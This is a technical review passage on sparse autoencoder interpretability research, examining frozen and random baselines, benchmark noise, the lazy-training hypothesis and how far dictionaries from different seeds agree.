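A latent with a random encoder vector can fire in a describable pattern because activations are unevenly spread through the space. Activations for the same word, or for passages on a similar topic, tend to lie close together. If a random vector points toward one of these groups, its latent fires on many members of the group and on little else. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the descriptions that Korznikov and colleagues quote from their best-scoring soft-frozen and frozen-encoder latents, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

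### Whether the frozen SAEs match trained ones

Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. (The 0.87 is 0.88 in the body of the paper.) No single baseline achieves all three scores. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder with covariance directions, which scores only 0.554 on editing, while the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which has a probing accuracy of only 0.659.

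The same problem affects the rows in their results that compare the "best frozen" variant with full training, because the best variant is chosen separately for each metric. Taking the highest of five noisy averages also favors a variant that scored high by chance. No frozen variant in the table comes close to the trained SAE on all three measures. Korznikov and colleagues advise other researchers to read the gaps metric by metric instead of as a single pass or fail.

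Top-5 probing shows the differences more clearly than top-1. With five latents, the trained SAE misclassifies 15% of texts, the covariance frozen decoder 20% and the soft-frozen decoder 28%. The soft-frozen decoder keeps 72% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing (0.5 accuracy) with one latent and 64% with five.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the gaps were statistically significant. Each metric had 30 comparisons, covering five frozen variants, two SAE types and three sets of activations. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of the 30 for top-1 probing and 20 of the 30 for editing. Many of the exceptions involve the soft-frozen decoder, which did significantly worse in only two of its six probing comparisons and none of its six editing comparisons. Without that variant, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 19 of 24 comparisons for probing and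 20 of 24 for editing.

A gap that is not significant may still be real, especially with three seeds. The covariance frozen decoder's top-1 accuracy is 0.029 below the trained SAE's, but given the spreads in the table, a gap would have to reach about 0.04 to be significant in this test. The test therefore cannot distinguish equal performance from a loss of three percentage points. Korznikov and colleagues report no significance tests for top-5 probing, but the same test applied to their figures shows that the gap of 0.052 is significant.

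Results at the other two sites are mixed. At layer 19 of Gemma, top-1 probing separates the SAEs more clearly, with the trained JumpReLU SAE scoring 0.813 and the best frozen variant 0.736. On Llama-3-8B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.766 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.752, a difference well within the spread between seeds.

### Editing scores that barely separate anything

RAVEL scores vary widely at layer 12 of Gemma, but at layer 19 and on Llama every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scores between 0.48 and 0.54. Scores in this range mean little, because a failed run also falls within it. On Llama, the JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-initialized frozen decoder explained none of the variance, yet its editing score was 0.485. The isotropic frozen decoder, which did not fail, had the same score, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.527.

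RAVEL averages a cause score and an isolation score, so an SAE can score close to 0.5 even if its edits change no answers. Such edits score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo scores 1 for cause and 0 for isolation, which also averages to 0.5.

The edits at these two sites may come too late. The SAE changes only the activation at the city's name, and by layer 19 of 26 the model may already have copied the needed facts to the activations at later words. This apparently has not happened by layer 12, since a bad reconstruction there can push the score well below 0.5. The covariance frozen encoder, which explains only 11% of the variance at that layer, scored 0.400.

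Editing is therefore an informative test at only one of the three sites, layer 12. There, the fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed all eight fully frozen variants, by 0.08 to 0.32. The only variant that performed comparably was the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are allowed to move.

### Why a random decoder can score well

The encoder still trains when the decoder is frozen. AutoInterp uses only the passages on which a latent fires, and sparse probing uses only the latents' values. Neither uses the decoder directions, so freezing them can affect these scores only by changing what the encoder learns.

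Training for reconstruction pushes an encoder to learn consistent patterns even when the dictionary is random. To reconstruct well, the encoder must turn on a latent when that latent's direction reduces the error, and similar activations need similar corrections. Since similar passages tend to produce similar activations, the latent will often fire on passages that have something in common. A description of the latent can therefore be accurate even though its decoder direction is arbitrary.

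*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested which scores depend on the decoder by auditing SAEBench, the most widely used suite of SAE tests, with two deliberately damaged SAEs. Chanin built both from a public Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the first, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. In the second, all the weights were random, and a single threshold kept L0 at about 125, the same as in the original.

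| SAE | Top-5 probing | AutoInterp | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.697 ± 0.004 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.290 ± 0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 ± 0.008 | 0.694 ± 0.012 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined the reconstruction and lowered the RAVEL score to the level for random weights, but it left the probing and AutoInterp scores unchanged. A good probing or AutoInterp score therefore cannot show that an SAE's directions are right.

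The SAE with random weights did clearly worse than the original on every test. Training the encoder, or at least training the SAE as a whole, therefore does improve the scores. But the scores of the random SAE are high enough to mislead. Chanin warns that someone who saw only its probing accuracy of 0.744 might take it for a weak but meaningful SAE. The frozen encoders of Korznikov and colleagues scored about the same on top-5 probing, 0.731 and 0.747, as one would expect, since probing ignores their trained decoders. (The two experiments used different dictionary sizes and sets of texts, so the agreement is only rough.)

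RAVEL uses the decoder but doesn't require any single direction to represent a concept. The mask can select many latents, and the edit depends on the sum of their contributions. A random dictionary can therefore support some edits if the encoder combines its directions well. This may be why frozen decoders scored 0.55 to 0.59 at layer 12, below the trained SAEs but far above the shuffled decoder's 0.29.

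### How far the scores can be trusted

Small gaps between SAEs mean little if a score changes each time someone runs the test. Chanin measured this by running each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE, a larger Gemma Scope one with 65,536 latents, changing only the random seed of the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five results, two single runs must differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. (The factor is $2.78\sqrt{2}$, which allows for noise in both runs and for estimating $s$ from only five results.)

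| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probing | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Top-5 probing | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Top-1 probing on 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| AutoInterp, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

By this standard, the 0.029 gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE in top-1 probing would be too small to interpret from single runs. The 0.052 gap in top-5 probing is more than four times the smallest reliable difference for that metric.

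AutoInterp is noisier when it samples fewer latents. Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the number that Korznikov and colleagues used, had standard deviations of around 0.01. If the version Korznikov and colleagues used is about as noisy, two single runs would have to differ by roughly 0.04 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 could easily be due to the choice of latents.

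These thresholds cover only the noise of the test itself, and retraining an SAE from another seed adds more. Chanin trained four closely related kinds of SAE from three seeds each. The kind of SAE accounted for 5% of the variance in top-1 probing scores and the training seed for 71%, with the rest coming from changes between checkpoints within a run. A different kind of SAE scored highest with each seed. For RAVEL, the seed-to-seed spread in the frozen-SAE experiments is 0.04 to 0.05, compared with the 0.001 that Chanin found for repeated tests of one SAE. So the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 in editing is no evidence that it is better.

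Two other SAEBench tests, which Korznikov and colleagues did not use, have a more basic problem, because their scores can fall as training proceeds. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how much the confusion decreases when the latents most associated with gender are turned off. Targeted probe perturbation turns off the latents most important for recognizing one profession and checks whether this harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others.

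Chanin followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Both scores fell for all four SAEs when the tests turned off 500 latents. Spurious correlation removal also fell for two of the four at its usual setting of ten latents. In a synthetic test with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. Comparisons with random baselines on either test would be hard to interpret, because ordinary training can lower the score.

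Sparse probing did better in the synthetic test. Across the 35 SAEs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the decoder directions matched the true features, depending on the kind of concept and the number of latents. Sparse probing ignores the decoder, but all 35 SAEs were trained in the usual way, so those with better encoders probably tended to have better decoders too. Freezing the decoder breaks that link. Probing accuracy can therefore be a reasonable guide to the dictionary when comparing ordinary SAEs, but not when one SAE has a random dictionary.

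Even for ordinary SAEs, probing accuracy saturates well before the dictionary is correct. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE in the synthetic test classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

### Randomizing the language model instead

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a different control, training the SAE normally but randomizing the language model. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they redrew all the model's weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomized the rest. They also tested the models before any training.

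On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, where randomized versions scored relatively low. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that no token had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to near chance.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because it preserves structure that is already in the text. If an input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ holds their strengths, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

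$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

A random linear map turns a sparse sum of directions into another sparse sum, with the same strengths and new directions. An SAE can recover those strengths, at least in part, even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks could make data look even sparser.

The latents from random models were simpler than those from trained ones, although their AutoInterp scores were similar. Many fired on a single word: one latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on "papers" and another on "trainers". Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity with entropy, which is lower when a latent's activity is concentrated on fewer tokens. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized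 models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Some latents in the trained model fired on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Average AutoInterp scores do not reflect this difference, because a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe.

The random-network and frozen-decoder controls rule out different inferences. SAEs on random networks score well, so a high AutoInterp score does not show that the language model learned the concept in the description. This control does not measure how much the SAE learned, because its encoder and decoder both trained freely. In the frozen-decoder control, the language model is fully trained, so the encoder may well be detecting concepts that the model uses. The high score there shows that a good description is not evidence of a meaningful decoder direction.

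The entropy results in Heap and colleagues' paper suggest that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and the paper does not claim otherwise. The same entropy measure could be applied to frozen SAEs. If latents with random decoder directions each fire mostly on a single word, their high AutoInterp scores would be much less surprising than if they respond to abstract concepts expressed in many different words.

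## The argument that trained dictionaries are lazy

Frozen dictionaries show how well an SAE performs when its directions cannot learn. They don't show how much the directions of an ordinary SAE do learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it may be very little. Under their lazy-training hypothesis, an SAE reconstructs well by making very small adjustments to encoder and decoder vectors that stay close to their random starting values, without finding new directions. Their argument has three premises:

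1. Early in training, the loss levels off while most decoder columns still point close to where they started.
2. An SAE whose columns must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions reconstructs activations almost as well as an SAE with no such limit.
3. In 2,304 dimensions, a dictionary that stays this close to a random start has almost no chance of containing the direction of any given model feature.

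Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the performance must come from combining nearly random directions efficiently. There appears to be no published reply to this argument. The calculations below do not come from a published paper, except those credited to Korznikov and colleagues.

### How far the columns move

The evidence on how far decoder columns move comes from a single JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160. Korznikov and colleagues compared the columns with their starting directions at two points and plotted histograms of the cosine similarities.

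| Training completed | Explained variance | Cosine similarity to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | Near the start for most columns |
| 10% | 0.82 | Near 0.8 in the text, near 1.0 in the caption |
| 100% | 0.86 | Not reported |

The disagreement between text and caption matters because a cosine of 0.99 is a turn of 8 degrees, while a cosine of 0.8 is a turn of 37 degrees. A larger problem is that Korznikov and colleagues give no cosines for the last 90% of the run (about 110,000 steps), though they write in the caption that columns stay near their random start "throughout training". At the full learning rate, gradient noise alone could turn a column more than 70 degrees over the whole run.

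Reconstruction also keeps improving during the early plateau, with unexplained variance falling from 20% at the first checkpoint to 14% at the end, a drop of almost a third. Directions can keep changing even after reconstruction stops improving. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that the loss levelled off by epoch 20, while agreement between dictionaries from different seeds rose for more than 1,000 epochs. Paulo and Belrose likewise found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), that longer training increased agreement between seeds. Korznikov and colleagues cite work on grokking by Kumar and colleagues in support of lazy training, but the networks in that work started lazy and learned features later, and results from the first tenth of a run cannot rule out the same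 pattern in dictionaries.

A histogram of columns also gives every latent the same weight, however often it fires. Suppose 5% of the latents, or 3,700 columns, account for half of all firings, and so for half of the terms summed in the reconstructions. Those columns could change direction completely without visibly changing the histogram. A dead latent, which never fires, may not change direction at all, so it looks perfectly lazy.

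Other results from the same paper suggest that decoder movement was already important 5% of the way through training. With JumpReLU and a fully frozen isotropic decoder, an SAE reaches an explained variance of only 0.457 after a full training run, while the unconstrained SAE reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps. Both trained their encoders, so most of the difference must come from the movement of decoder columns, even though that movement looks small in the histogram.

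The soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE, which must keep every column within 37 degrees of its start, finished at 0.789, which is 0.011 below the unconstrained SAE's score at the 5% mark. If every column of the unconstrained SAE had still been within 37 degrees at that point, the soft-frozen SAE could have reached the same state and then improved on it. Its lower score suggests that some columns of the unconstrained SAE had already turned further. The evidence is weak, because the gap is small and the paper gives the unconstrained SAE's final score as 0.86 in one place and 0.852 in another. The gap could also arise because forcing columns back within the limit slows training.

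Some indirect evidence about where columns end up comes from other SAEs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measures the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These cosines are substantially higher than for random directions. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, an angle of less than 14 degrees. If two such latents started from random directions, they were initially about 85 to 90 degrees apart, so at least one of them must have turned by about 35 degrees or more. But this applies to very few latents, and the more moderate cosines of the rest are compatible with much smaller turns.

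### How much a limited turn contributes

Korznikov and colleagues build the soft-frozen decoder by starting from isotropic random directions and checking every column after each training step. If a column's cosine similarity with its starting direction has fallen below the threshold, they move it back to the edge of the permitted region, a cap on the sphere centred on that direction. They mostly used a threshold of 0.8 but also tried stricter ones. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its last column is the share of the gap between the frozen and the unconstrained decoder that the permitted movement closes.

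| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest turn | Explained variance | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.734 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.785 | 84% |
| No limit | any | 0.852 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the movement also closes 84% of the gap at layer 19 and 80% on Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little the limit reduces performance. The soft-frozen decoder loses about 8% of the trained SAE's explained variance at layer 12 and matches a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU type. The difference is larger when measured by error, since unexplained variance rises by almost half, from 14.8% to 21.5%.

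But the comparison with the frozen decoder is more informative about random directions. Letting them turn by 18 degrees raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691, a gain that would be small if the random directions were responsible for the performance. Replacing every direction with one drawn to match the covariance of the activations raises explained variance only to 0.570, so the trained directions probably capture more than where the activations vary most.

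The gain also shows in the number of active latents. The soft-frozen decoder explains 0.785 of the variance with 160 active latents per token. By the chance calculation for random dictionaries, a frozen isotropic decoder would need about 1,400, or somewhat fewer with a well-trained encoder. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), random-decoder SAEs also had more active latents than trained SAEs in every setting and still left more of the variance unexplained. In one setting, they left 18.5% unexplained with 1,177 active latents.

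Small turns have such a large effect because random directions are so poor to begin with. Write a column that has turned to the edge of its cap as

$$d = \tau\, d^0 + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\;u,$$

where $d^0$ is its starting direction, $\tau$ is the threshold and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $d^0$. Training chooses $u$, and the limit doesn't restrict it. In the chance calculation, a latent selected from a random dictionary has a typical cosine of only 0.066 with the activation it helps reconstruct. If $u$ has a cosine of $c$ with the activations on which the latent fires, the column's cosine with such an activation is about

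$$0.066\,\tau + c\sqrt{1-\tau^2}.$$

Squaring this and multiplying by 160 active latents gives $s$ from the chance calculation, and the explained variance is again $s/(1+s)$. With $c = 0.17$, the formula gives 0.68, 0.74 and 0.79 for the three thresholds, and the measured values are 0.69, 0.73 and 0.79. At a threshold of 0.8, the learned part makes up 36% of the column's squared length but accounts for two thirds of its match with the activation.

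This crude model treats all latents alike, puts every column at the edge of its cap and ignores any cancellation of errors between columns, and the value of $c$ was picked to fit. Still, one value fits all three thresholds and also gives 0.84 for a decoder with no limit, close to the measured 0.852. With no limit, the best result comes from turning the columns about 69 degrees, but the last 30 degrees or so add only about 0.05. So the small drop caused by the limit may simply reflect diminishing returns, and it is compatible with large movement in an unconstrained SAE.

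### What the spherical-cap bound excludes

The argument that limited movement cannot reach model features uses the same bound as the chance level for matching. Korznikov and colleagues consider the set of directions that have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with at least one starting column, which are the directions a column of the soft-frozen decoder could take. By the bound, a feature whose direction is unrelated to the random start has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying in this set.

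The calculation correctly rules out a column that points exactly along the feature. But a column can still turn partway toward the feature, so Korznikov and colleagues are wrong to infer from this that the soft-frozen decoder is unlikely to align with features "beyond chance initialization".

A column can turn 37 degrees toward a feature $f$ perpendicular to its starting direction, which makes $u = f$ and gives the column a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The closest of the 73,728 starting directions is about 85 degrees from the feature, a cosine of 0.09, so its column can get within 48 degrees, a cosine of 0.67. Even under the strictest threshold, 0.95, a column can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature.

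By the same bound, the chance that any of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of at least 0.6 with a given feature is below $10^{-175}$. If a soft-frozen dictionary matched a known feature this well, the match would be overwhelming evidence that the dictionary had learned something during training. For comparison, ordinary SAEs in Chanin's synthetic tests had average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 with the true features.

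The bound still matters for feature recovery. In their synthetic experiments, Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered when some column has a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. A soft-frozen column could meet that standard only if its starting direction had a cosine of at least 0.28 with the feature, and the chance that any column starts that close is below $10^{-34}$. So a soft-frozen decoder can't recover features by that criterion, and its good scores show that an SAE can do well on some tests without recovering features in this sense.

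An SAE reconstructs with sums of columns, however, and a sum can point where no single column can. Suppose $r$ latents have all turned as far as allowed toward the same feature and fire together with equal strength. Their learned parts add up, while their random parts partly cancel. The cosine between the sum and the feature is

$$\frac{0.6\sqrt{r}}{\sqrt{0.36\,r + 0.64}},$$

which is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. This uses up several of the 160 active latents on one feature, which may be part of the reason that the soft-frozen decoder reconstructs less well than an unconstrained one. Nobody has reported whether its latents actually cooperate in this way.

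### Whether this would be lazy training

Korznikov and colleagues call the adjustments "vanishingly small", a phrase also used in formal definitions of laziness. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), for example, defines the lazy regime by a vanishingly small change in a network's hidden representations, meaning one that shrinks toward zero as a parameter of the network goes to its limit. A turn of 37 degrees is not small in this sense. It moves the tip of a unit vector by 0.63, about eight times the 0.08 that each of 160 active columns would need to move to correct an error equal in length to the activation.

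Such a turn would also change the tangent kernel. The part of the kernel that comes from training the encoder contains a term $d_j d_j^{\top}$ for every latent that two tokens share. If a column turns to a cosine of $\tau$ with its start, the size of the change in this term, relative to the term itself, is

$$\lVert d_j d_j^{\top} - d_j^0 d_j^{0\top}\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\tau^2}.$$

This is 0.85 at a cosine of 0.8 and 0.44 at 0.95. In a dense network, changes in many units can average out, but two tokens often share only a few SAE latents, which leaves less room for averaging. A soft-frozen SAE with many columns at the edge of their caps is therefore probably not lazy in the technical sense, even if the same latents keep firing on the same tokens.

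The evidence also leaves out the encoder. The hypothesis covers both the encoder and the decoder, but the histograms show only decoder columns, and the soft-frozen decoder experiment leaves the encoder free to change. Latents could come to fire on entirely different tokens, which would count as feature learning in training theory, without affecting either result.

The evidence supports small movement, but not the other three properties that often accompany it in lazy networks. That evidence covers most decoder columns in the first tenth of one run. Nobody has measured the kernel. The frozen decoder's score of 0.430 counts against the claim that random directions suffice for reconstruction. Dependence on the seed is compatible with either regime.

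Even if an SAE were lazy, that would not show that its performance comes from random directions. A lazy network stores what it has learned in small changes to many weights, and removing those changes would return it to its untrained state. An SAE can therefore learn a lot even if its weights move little, and its interpretability depends on whether they move toward anything the language model uses.

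### Measurements that could settle it

The simplest missing measurement is the cosine similarity between each latent's initial and final vectors in an ordinary training run, for both the encoder and the decoder. Weighting each latent by how often it fires would show whether the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are also the ones whose vectors moved.

A stricter threshold would be a better test of laziness. If corrections spread over the active columns as they would in a lazy network, the dictionary should reconstruct well even when its columns keep a cosine of about 0.997 with their starting values. The crude model above, however, predicts an explained variance of only about 0.5 at that threshold. Computing the kernel at several checkpoints would test laziness directly.

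None of this would show whether the learned part of a column is meaningful. To test this, one could train two soft-frozen SAEs from different seeds, subtract from each column its component along its own starting direction, and rescale the remainder to length one. This gives the vector $u$ for every latent. Many of these vectors should have close matches in the other run if training turns columns toward features of the language model, whereas matches should be near chance if the adjustments are specific to each random dictionary.

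Comparing whole columns could miss this agreement. Suppose two columns start perpendicular to each other and both turn 37 degrees toward the same feature. Their learned parts are identical, but the cosine between the columns is only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, because their random parts are still perpendicular. A test that required a cosine of, say, 0.7 would count them as different.

Both SAEs are likely to turn their columns toward the axes along which activations vary most, and this alone would raise the cosines between their learned parts above 0.09. A suitable control would be to train two more soft-frozen SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations, and use the agreement between their learned parts as the chance level. Only agreement above that level would be evidence of shared sparse directions.

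### How the paper's conclusion changed

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that "SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary posted with the abstract on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines".

In the abstract of the revised version, listed for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Korznikov and colleagues report almost the same results but draw a narrower conclusion. They now write that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features", and they offer the frozen baselines as a protocol for future evaluations. In an appendix, they still present the soft-frozen decoder's performance as strong support for the lazy-training hypothesis, but in the discussion they say they do not claim a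 confirmed mechanism.

The narrower conclusion requires only that an SAE without meaningful directions can score well, not that trained SAEs are lazy. The fully frozen decoder has no meaningful directions by construction, and its scores on AutoInterp and probing, which ignore decoder directions, support the conclusion. The soft-frozen decoder scores higher but is weaker evidence, because its columns may have turned a substantial part of the way toward real features. Its high scores might then reflect something it has learned.

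## Agreement between independently started runs

If training finds directions that are present in the activations, two SAEs that start from different random weights should end up with many of the same ones. Researchers test this by training an SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and comparing the dictionaries. A direction that appears in every run must come from the data and the training objective, which all the runs share. If a direction appears in only one run, it may be left over from that run's starting weights. It may also appear because several dictionaries fit the data equally well and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

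In the main comparisons, between 30% and 75% of latents reappear in a second run, and those that reappear most reliably account for most of the reconstruction. This much agreement also means that many decoder directions finish training far from their initial values, which is strong evidence against the lazy-training hypothesis for fully trained SAEs.

Several of these experiments also fix the order of the training tokens, so only the starting weights differ. Runs that also shuffled the data might agree less.

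### Matching two dictionaries

Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. A comparison therefore starts by computing the cosine similarity between every direction in the first dictionary and every direction in the second.

The simplest method is to compute each first-dictionary direction's best-match cosine, which is its highest cosine with any direction in the second dictionary. Two directions can have the same best match, so a dictionary with several near-copies of one direction can look better matched than it is. One-to-one matching avoids this by allowing each direction only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine.

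Suppose one SAE has directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, another has $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the cosines are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_1$ as their best match, with an average cosine of 0.875. The Hungarian algorithm pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ because their cosines total 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the other pairing. The average cosine is then 0.825.

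In practice the two methods give similar results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a 98% overlap between the sets of latents that the two methods counted as matched. Finding best matches also takes much less computation. On SAEs with 131,000 latents, the Hungarian algorithm took EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

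Other choices affect the result more. Some researchers report the average cosine, while others count the latents above a threshold, usually 0.7. Some compare only decoder directions, while others require the encoder vectors to match too. Dead latents can also lower a score, even though they have no bearing on whether the latents in use agree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore leaves out latents whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.1 or less with each other.

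An average cosine is also hard to interpret without the chance level. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, reports an average of about 0.35 after one-to-one matching and takes this as evidence that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. But the chance level depends on the width of the layer, and with 64 dimensions and 512 latents, random dictionaries would also average about 0.35.

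### How much two runs share

The best-known comparison is Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every run. They matched the dictionaries separately by encoder vectors and by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

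By this rule, two runs on Pythia shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%. An earlier EleutherAI blog post reported 53% for the same Pythia layer, number of tokens and rule, so the 42% figure may be uncertain by about ten points.

The threshold of 0.7 has some basis in the data, because the cosines fall into two groups. Latents that had the same partner in both matchings averaged a cosine of 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33. According to EleutherAI, the threshold excludes more than 99% of the latents with different partners in the two matchings.

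Paulo and Belrose then compared nine seeds. About 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of having no counterpart in each new run, only about 1% would have none in all eight. So some latents must reappear in most runs, while others almost never do. The share of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly as they added more seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

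Latents without a counterpart can still be easy to describe. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the second SAE seemed to respond to fragments of words, and the cosine between the two was 0.10, no better than chance. On average, however, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

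### Latents that reappear and latents that do not

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They trained each one on a billion tokens, with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average was about 0.75, so one would expect to find about three quarters of an SAE's latents again in a single new run.

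About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of them.

To test how much each group contributes, they switched off some latents and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it substantially. The language model's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when these reconstructions replaced the original activations.

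Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A language model wrote descriptions of both. Excluding descriptions that scored poorly, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on phrases such as "no longer". Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group 88% of the time.

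How often a latent fires explains part of the difference in how well latents match across runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Matched latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. Slow learning of rare latents would produce this pattern. But Paulo and Belrose found many frequent latents without a counterpart in another run, so lack of training data cannot be the only reason.

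### Whether unstable latents share a subspace

A latent can fail to reappear in a second run even when both runs learn the same region of activation space. For example, if activations vary within a plane, one SAE may describe the plane with two directions and another may use the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees within that plane. The individual directions then have no close match across runs, although both pairs span the same plane.

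Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable latents in GPT-2 occupy similar parts of the space in every run, although their exact directions differ. They trained a linear classifier to tell whether a latent was unstable from its decoder direction alone. The classifier worked almost as well on a dictionary from another seed as on the one it was trained on, with F1 scores of around 0.7 on both. The leading axes of the unstable directions in one run also captured most of the spread of the unstable directions in another.

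Unstable directions effectively span 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of a direction's squared length, so some of the overlap between seeds is due to chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data to show how such instability can arise. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

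Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain that 25%. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and among 20 random directions in a plane, at least one falls within 46 degrees of any given direction more than 99% of the time. So if the latents had stayed in the plane, nearly all would have counted as matched. They must have picked up components outside the plane that differed between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their mechanism may not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

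Agreement between seeds also distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which AutoInterp scores can fail to do. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although descriptions of the latents could still score well. Training an SAE on the activations of a network that processes text is therefore not enough to make its directions reproducible.

### Agreement rises after reconstruction levels off

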